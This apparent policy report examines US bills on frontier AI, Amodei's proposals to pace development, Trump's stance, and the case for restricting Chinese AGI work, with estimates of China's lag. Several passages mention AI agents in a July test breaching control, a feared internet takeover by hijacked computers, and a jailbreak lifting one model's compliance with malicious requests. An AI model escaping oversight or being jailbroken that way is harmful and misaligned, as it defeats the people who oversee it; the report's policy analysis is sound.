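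The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test sets no upper limit on risk. An evaluator who believed a model would cure several major diseases could approve it despite a substantial chance of disaster, and one who doubted the cures could reject the same model. The companies would also pay the evaluators, although the bill requires evaluators to show that they are independent of the industry.

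Despite the lack of standards, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

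These rules would probably have required OpenAI to report the July breach as a loss of control. The Secretary's power to suspend the models would have been less certain, because the breach did little damage and a suspension order requires a risk of much greater harm.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the new regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate individual models below its threshold.

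The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the government order a slowdown or shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The Department of Homeland Security could act after an incident involving a system that cost more than $100 million to train and had earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill's coverage is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's because it includes only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore probably not have applied to the breach, judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revenue condition could also exempt a new model for its first year on sale.

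### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Some of the ideas in these bills also come from Amodei, the head of a company they would regulate. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Models have since become far more useful to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

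AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face breach had changed Amodei's mind about the urgency. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be capable enough to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Amodei has unusually good information about what is coming, but this is a personal forecast, and it depends on future models behaving as badly as the ones in the July test.

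The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

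In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competitors who agree to slow down together could break antitrust law. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

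On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned some of this into principles for American legislation. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes them, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

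The most specific proposal is that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. If every generation had to wait that long, a company could complete at most about four to six rounds of self-improvement in a year, however fast its models worked. An inspector could check the dates fairly easily. The wait would not limit how much a model improved in each round, so it would work best together with the safety thresholds.

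Amodei opposes a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead. Casar replied the same day: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The underlying objection is that a company should not decide for itself how fast it can safely go. Anthropic makes money from better models and competes with the firms it is asking to slow down. Its judgement may be honest, but voters cannot overrule it.

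Amodei answers that the voluntary steps are only a start and that governments should require them of everyone. This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wants to police itself, since embedded evaluators and a power to block models would limit Anthropic too. It is less convincing on who should design the rules, because a leading company has an interest in safeguards that it already meets and its rivals do not. Amodei also said that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but the company chose the length of that delay and could have ended it at any time.

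### The White House Accord and Trump's position

The federal government's current safeguard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (here meaning all AI), a set of promises that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has called it "morally binding", which in practice means a company can break it without a legal penalty.

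In early December the White House task force on AI gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors and have internal safety teams in place. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Because the standards are due a month after the auditors, the first audits may have to rely on each company's own rules. Auditors could still find problems such as a company ignoring its own policy, but they could not compare companies fairly.

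Trump's statements about AI risk have changed several times. In mid-September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. About two weeks later he signed the accord. In early November he accepted guardrails in principle, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

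Trump's tone has softened more than the policy has. Throughout the autumn he preferred what AP calls "self-policing" and resisted anything that might hold the industry back, because he saw AI as vital to global competition and the American stock market. This is the clearest case of fear of foreign competitors working against domestic safeguards. But the administration's testing framework suggests that it will accept considerable government involvement if the White House controls it and Congress does not write it into law.

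### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result does not show how many of these voters cared about frontier AI and how many about electricity bills.

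The majorities let Democrats choose which bills get a hearing and a vote. But any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants the kill switch bill passed before then. In the new Senate, most bills will still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority delay a vote indefinitely, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes.

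A presidential veto would be much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted and all the Democrats supported the override, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump could therefore probably block any of the bills described here, even one with a handful of Republican sponsors. He may be less willing to veto a safeguard that Congress attaches to a law he needs, such as the annual defence bill.

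Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent, and incoming Democratic leaders have promised many of both. Nvidia will be one target. Support for tighter export controls on chips has also grown in both parties.

State governments can also act without Trump's signature, and California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI safety. Technology companies want Congress to replace such laws with a single national standard. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan changed that clause in November so that stricter state laws would survive. Neither MONITOR nor SAFE would override those laws either. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the elections, so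 more states may pass similar laws. Trump can resist them through an executive order from December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholds some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers "onerous".

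## The case for restricting Chinese work on AGI

Amodei wants American laboratories to slow down, while Trump in September called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Yet both think the United States must stay ahead of China. The fullest argument for doing this by holding China back has five premises:

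1. Whoever first has AGI gains a large and perhaps lasting advantage in power.
2. The Chinese party-state would use that advantage for military dominance or repression.
3. China could build AGI first, or soon after the United States.
4. China's progress depends on inputs that the United States and its allies control.
5. Denying China those inputs costs less than it gains.

If all five premises are true, the United States and its allies should deny China the inputs, but the argument fails if any one is false. For example, refusing to sell China something it can make for itself would achieve little. Someone who gave each of the first four premises an 80% chance, independently of the others, would put the chance that all four are true at only about 41%. That could still justify a restriction, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down, but the decision would depend heavily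 on the restriction's downsides.

### How supporters make the case

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* appeared in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones in some respects. Amodei predicted that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that the United States and China would both have such systems if China could get that many chips, but that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, they might then turn that lead into a lasting one.

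Amodei did not expect a balance between the two countries to last. He thought that even with equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses. Because it also has a huge industrial base, it might then take the lead "not just for AI but for everything". Supporters of restrictions therefore want a lead rather than parity. Amodei added that the goal was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still benefit from AI in science and medicine. Chip controls cannot easily separate military from civilian uses, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army.

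Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, says more about repression. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, which has limited their reach, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. It also warns that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI. It thinks the tighter controls and the action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

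Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained the focus on hardware in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He called advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also testified that China added more than ten times as much net generating capacity as the United States in 2024 and produces far more graduates in science and engineering, but Washington can do little about these advantages.

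Supporters disagree about how strong China is. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee that China was short of talent as well as capital and chips. One estimate, in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts China six to seven months behind, which is close enough to worry people who expect AGI soon.

American officials usually state the conclusion without giving the reasoning behind it. In June 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain". Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) includes both remarks.

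Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument, because the restrictions it recommends would weaken Chinese competitors whose models are often cheaper. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's own estimates, such as how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, therefore warrant some caution.

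But an interested party can still be right, and Anthropic has given up some customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, although this also makes distillation harder. People who do not sell AI models have reached similar conclusions. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to American national security.

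### Would the first AGI bring dominance?

Philosophers call a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that building AGI first would provide one. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to expect that at some level the leader could dominate everyone below, including a rival only one level behind. But perhaps the leader would have to be much further ahead, for example at level 30 when the rival was at level 15, in which case a lead of a few months would not be decisive.

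A rival can also shorten the lead by stealing the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale. Only the top level would stop a determined state, and experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. A spy who copied the weights of the first AGI would save China years of work, though China would still need chips to run it.

The argument also does not show that having a better model means having more power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would lead in. The United States could have the best model while China had more factories using AI. To get drones from a better model, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. Chhabra's own figures support this objection, since they show that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's and its shipbuilding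 capacity is more than 200 times as large.

The same figures can also support restrictions. If industry matters so much, a slightly better AI model would not let the United States dominate China, but an equally good model might make China the stronger of the two. A supporter of restrictions can conclude that the United States needs a large lead in AI to make up for its weaker industry. This is an argument for preventing Chinese dominance and does not imply that the United States would become dominant.

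Some critics think that how quickly a country puts AI to use matters more than whether it reaches AGI first. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that AI has no threshold beyond which one country gains a decisive advantage. Armed forces need tested models that suit a particular task, and the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, so a six-month lead in the laboratory can be of little use to it.

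Anthropic concedes much of this. It writes in its paper that the competition has no finish line and that China could more than make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But it argues that chip controls would slow both China's model development and its adoption of AI, because using models also takes compute. This is only partly convincing, since in the paper's own pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies win customers around the world with cheaper, second-tier models running on older chips.

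The strongest reply to these critics is based on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems did most AI research, the country with the best system and the most chips could improve its AI faster than its rivals, and a small lead would grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen but regard it as an open question, partly because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

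The claim about lasting dominance is therefore unproven, but a smaller advantage can still matter. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything comparable. Such an attack would not require factories. A lead like this can be dangerous even though it would shrink as defenders repaired the flaws.

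### Who would control a Chinese AGI?

China's government already uses AI for repression, which is strong evidence that it would use more advanced AI the same way. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. They did this with much weaker AI than today's, so denying China AGI would limit the growth of such systems but not end them.

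The risk of Chinese military dominance over other countries is harder to establish, since it depends on both ability and intention. In September Amodei wrote that Chinese projects could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard thinks the argument is "more asserted than demonstrated". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence.

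Supporters answer that a government can't safely plan around a rival's present intentions. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra argues that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security agencies after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Since then, it has been safe to assume that the army and the intelligence services will get any commercial technology they can use. This is a good reason to treat a Chinese company's AI as available to the Chinese state, but it doesn't establish what the state would do with a large advantage.

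Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. Anthropic answers that elected governments deserve more trust than authoritarian ones. That is a fair reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it depends on elections and courts still being able to constrain a president who controlled such a system.

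These arguments depend on the assumption that someone would control AGI. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of rogue machines. He then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). But the machines in the film are under no one's control, and if AGI escaped its makers' control, it would hardly matter whether they were Chinese or American.

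Bauschard says Amodei is inconsistent in the same way, because he warns that AI could escape human control and then treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This criticism is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases. Amodei says that Chinese projects will run risks of losing control that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that China could dominate democracies if it avoided those risks. Bauschard and Amodei actually disagree about whether American laboratories are much safer.

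Anthropic offers some evidence that they are. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are large, but they concern openness and misuse by customers, and do not show which country's laboratories are more likely to lose control of a system. The July breach happened at OpenAI, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic and others have had similar, less severe incidents.

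A supporter of restrictions could still argue that fewer projects mean fewer chances of an accident, even if American and Chinese laboratories are equally careless. This is a sound reason to slow Chinese laboratories, but it also applies to American ones. It supports combining restrictions with safeguards, not restricting China while American companies go as fast as they can.

### What restrictions could cost

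The most obvious cost of chip controls is commercial. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that they shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave that market to Chinese competitors. Strict controls might be worth this cost if superintelligence were near and required American chips. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman agree that much depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive. They think China is racing at full speed, so they would tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability" if AI were accelerating towards superintelligence.

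In its February commentary, Brookings judged that AI progress had levelled off. That judgement was soon out of date. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a single month that spring than in all of 2025, and by September Amodei was warning that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. The conditional argument still holds, but the pace of progress now favours the supporters of controls.

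The timing of AGI also affects how much harm the controls do, because they encourage China to develop its own chips. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come between 2026 and 2030. On that timetable, the United States gets most of the benefits of the controls before most of the harms. If AGI takes 20 years, the United States will have given up a market and helped to create a strong competitor. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began. This is true, so the controls deserve only part of the blame.

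The more serious possible cost is a race that makes everyone less safe. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, provoke a war, or help to create AI that nobody controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first:

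| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would be so dangerous that each side's payoff from it should be 1 instead of 2. This change alone would not stop the race, because 1 is still better than the 0 a side gets by holding back while the other races. The critics also need to show that racing alone is worth less than it seems, or that one country's choice affects the other's, and they argue for both. If racing alone were worth less than 3, the payoff when both hold back, each side would do best by holding back, provided it trusted the other to do the same.

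Restrictions can damage that trust, but a country can impose them without racing. Critics use "racing" to mean refusing to limit one's own AI development while also trying to slow a rival's. A government that denied China chips but also slowed its own laboratories could avoid many of the dangers they describe. One of their main worries, for example, is that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models, which is an objection to fast American development more than to chip shortages in China.

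America could still provoke China even if it developed AI more slowly. Bauschard suggests that Beijing might see a large American lead as "a closing window" and act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues think a war to stop a rival's AI project is possible but see reasons to doubt it would happen, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. The risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

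China resents the restrictions. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The two presidents were still expected to discuss AI at their meeting later that month. The Chinese reaction shows that restrictions strain diplomatic relations, though it is weak evidence that they have made Chinese laboratories work faster or take more risks.

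Amodei replies that restrictions do not start a race, because the United States and China will race by default. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and holding its rival back leaves more time to be careful. This argument works well against people who would otherwise speed up, but it is less persuasive against critics who would try to reach an agreement first.

Washington has not followed that advice either. The Trump administration resisted binding safeguards at home and, in December 2025, decided to let China buy better chips. Rendall and colleagues take the looser chip rules as a sign that the United States, too, is not consistently racing.

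### Weaker versions of the argument

The official reason for the 2022 US chip export controls was to keep advanced chips from China's military, a goal that a government can support without believing in AGI. The argument requires only that current or near-future AI would help China's armed forces, that controls can slow their access to it, and that the drawbacks of the controls are acceptable. It doesn't depend on whether AGI would bring lasting dominance. The evidence for it is also better than for arguments about AGI, since China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

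This military argument is the hardest for critics to rebut, but it justifies only narrower restrictions. A drone may need only a small model and an older chip, in which case withholding the newest chips would not stop China from using it. Controls make more sense for abilities that depend on the best models, such as finding unknown flaws in software. If Chhabra is right that any Chinese company's AI can reach the army, the controls also have to cover civilian companies, which would again do commercial and diplomatic harm.

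Other supporters want a lead because it would leave time for safety work. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagined that the United States was two years ahead and could spend six months of that making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, neither would dare to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly wrote in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of its lead. This argument assumes that falling behind would be bad enough to stop the United States from slowing down, but not that AGI would bring lasting dominance.

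The argument that restricting Chinese work would give American companies more time for safety assumes that they would use the time that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The White House Accord and Anthropic's voluntary delay are small steps toward safety. The argument would be strong if Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act. Until then, a company can use any extra months to build a more powerful model, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

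A third reason to want a lead, according to Bessent, is that it makes China willing to negotiate. During the Beijing summit in May, he said keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic likewise expects a large lead to give Washington more influence over Beijing.

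The history fits this explanation only loosely. In February 2025, more than two years after the chip controls began, Amodei understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest in talks on AI safety. By the spring of 2026 they were more interested. The American lead may have helped, but AI had also become more dangerous, which gave Beijing its own reason to talk.

Restrictions are useful in a negotiation only if China can gain something by agreeing. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, China cannot get them eased by slowing down. Washington could offer something else, such as research on keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use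 of nuclear weapons. To use the controls as leverage, however, Washington would have to say which ones it would lift and what China would have to do in return.

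## What China is trying to build and how far behind it is

The case for restrictions assumes that China could build AGI first, or soon after the United States. Whether it could depends on what Chinese companies and the Chinese state are each trying to build, and how soon either could succeed. People often confuse the companies' goals with the state's, treating a start-up founder's ambitions as evidence of a government plan.

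### What the companies want

Several leading Chinese AI companies openly aim to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written in April 2025 as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", collects their statements. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the company's ultimate goal and argued that it would create the largest industry in the world, because wages make up half of world GDP.

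Robin Li, the head of Baidu, was less sure. He said that even the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. Bold statements also help founders recruit staff and raise money. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have kept releasing stronger general-purpose models, which is at least consistent with what they say.

### What the state wants

In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan lists AGI theory as a topic for exploratory research. But the central government had not formally made AGI a policy goal, according to a study the consultancy Sinolytics finished in March 2025.

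Analysts disagree most about a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2023. The leaders stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's Believer argues that they must have had human-level AI in mind, since everyone was discussing it in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The Skeptic points to an article published a couple of months later in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, which explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks rather than just one.

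The Skeptic's reading also fits better with what officials later funded. The industry ministry supported projects under this heading to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. It put the topic in the same funding round as humanoid robots and the metaverse. Provinces such as Guangdong and Anhui issued plans for AGI too, but these mostly covered uses like health care, city management and self-driving cars.

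Kyle Chan told a House committee much the same a year later. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) writes that the "goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve the rest of the economy. The government's "AI Plus" policy promotes AI in manufacturing, medicine, science, education and public services. The current Five-Year Plan prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on semiconductors.

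Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Beijing can evidently concentrate money and people, and it has chosen to do so for chips rather than AGI. That should only slightly reassure people who fear a Chinese AGI project, because DeepSeek and Alibaba could use the chips to pursue AGI whatever the government built them for.

Beijing's tolerance of open-weight models is further evidence for the sceptics. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models. Yet in July 2026 President Xi Jinping committed China to open source, in a speech that ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes as his most substantive on AI so far. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former US government adviser, attributes 75%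 of this tolerance to strategic blindness about AI's risks. He attributes the rest to a shortage of compute, which makes it hard for Chinese companies to run their models for customers themselves.

Some parts of the state do seem to want AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring routes to it other than large models, including embodied AI. The usual comparisons of chatbots would not detect such progress. No one can rule out a secret programme either, although a large one would need a lot of chips, which Chinese companies are already short of.

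China's priorities could also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing shifts between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how strong it thinks its technology and economy are. ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in its debate but names two warning signs: public statements change in tone, and the government or big investors start concentrating resources in a few projects. If American AI systems began visibly improving themselves, Beijing might change its tone and concentrate resources quite quickly.

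### Turning scores into months

Researchers compare existing models because there is no agreed test for AGI. In 2026, their estimates of China's lag ranged from a few weeks to about eight months.

The smallest-looking gap comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating, but this percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. It is more useful to convert the difference into a win rate:

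1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would therefore prefer the American model about 56% of the time. (Hajdari gives the gap in May 2023 as more than 1,300 points, which is probably a mistake because it would imply a win rate above 99.9%.) DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind in February 2025, so by this measure China had lost ground a year later. Arena also measures which answers people like, and a much more capable model may not win more votes on easy questions.

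Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. That estimate seems to come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has analysed the same index, so it probably doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's figure.

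Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 points a month. At that rate, a lag of six and a half months equals about 7.6 points.

Converting points back into months is less reliable. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months, but Epoch estimated the lag at four. The best closed models had probably been improving faster than their long-run average. When the leading models improve faster, the same gap in points equals fewer months, so a fall from seven months to four does not necessarily mean that the gap in ability has narrowed.

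Another problem is that progress comes in steps. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to deal with this. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, the next one scores 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in October. Matching the Chinese model to the American model just above it gives a gap of three months. Matching it to the one just below gives nine months, and drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives six.

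The scores are also uncertain. Epoch scored DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at 144.6, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. That range spans more than five months of progress at the usual rate, so a difference of a month or two between estimates may mean nothing.

### The latest Chinese models

Claims that the gap is two to three months rely mainly on public benchmarks and open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but 93 days behind. It scored 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on a scale not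 comparable with Epoch's.

Raschka's method matches each model to the next one up, so it tends to give a short lag. It also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are secret, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched the model in mid-November and says it can rival the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the company has an obvious interest in that comparison.

Estimates of the gap are lowest on the day a Chinese model comes out and then grow until the next one. The early estimates can mislead, as they did with Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. When K3 came out in July, it beat the top American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) followed the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, put the gap at a few weeks,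 according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. K3 ranked third on one general index that month, but newer American models had pushed it to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

K3 was also much weaker at some tasks than at others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. Chris McGuire, in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), took this to mean a lag of about six months. This result matters more for security than a web design ranking does, because hacking is one of the abilities that most worry governments.

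Even there, Chinese models have been catching up. Britain's AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy.

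The longest recent estimate of the gap comes from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In an online forum thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter suggested that DeepSeek had tuned the model for public benchmarks and that it did worse on tests its makers had not seen. The commenter also raised the possibility of national bias, since an American agency had found American models best on tests that only it could run. Both explanations are possible, but AISI's separate results make simple national bias less likely.

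Most of this evidence is consistent with a lag of three to eight months. The low end applies to public benchmarks just after a Chinese release, and the high end to unfamiliar tests and some security work. All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies may have better ones in private. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Chinese AI leaders suspect they do.

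### Compute and spending

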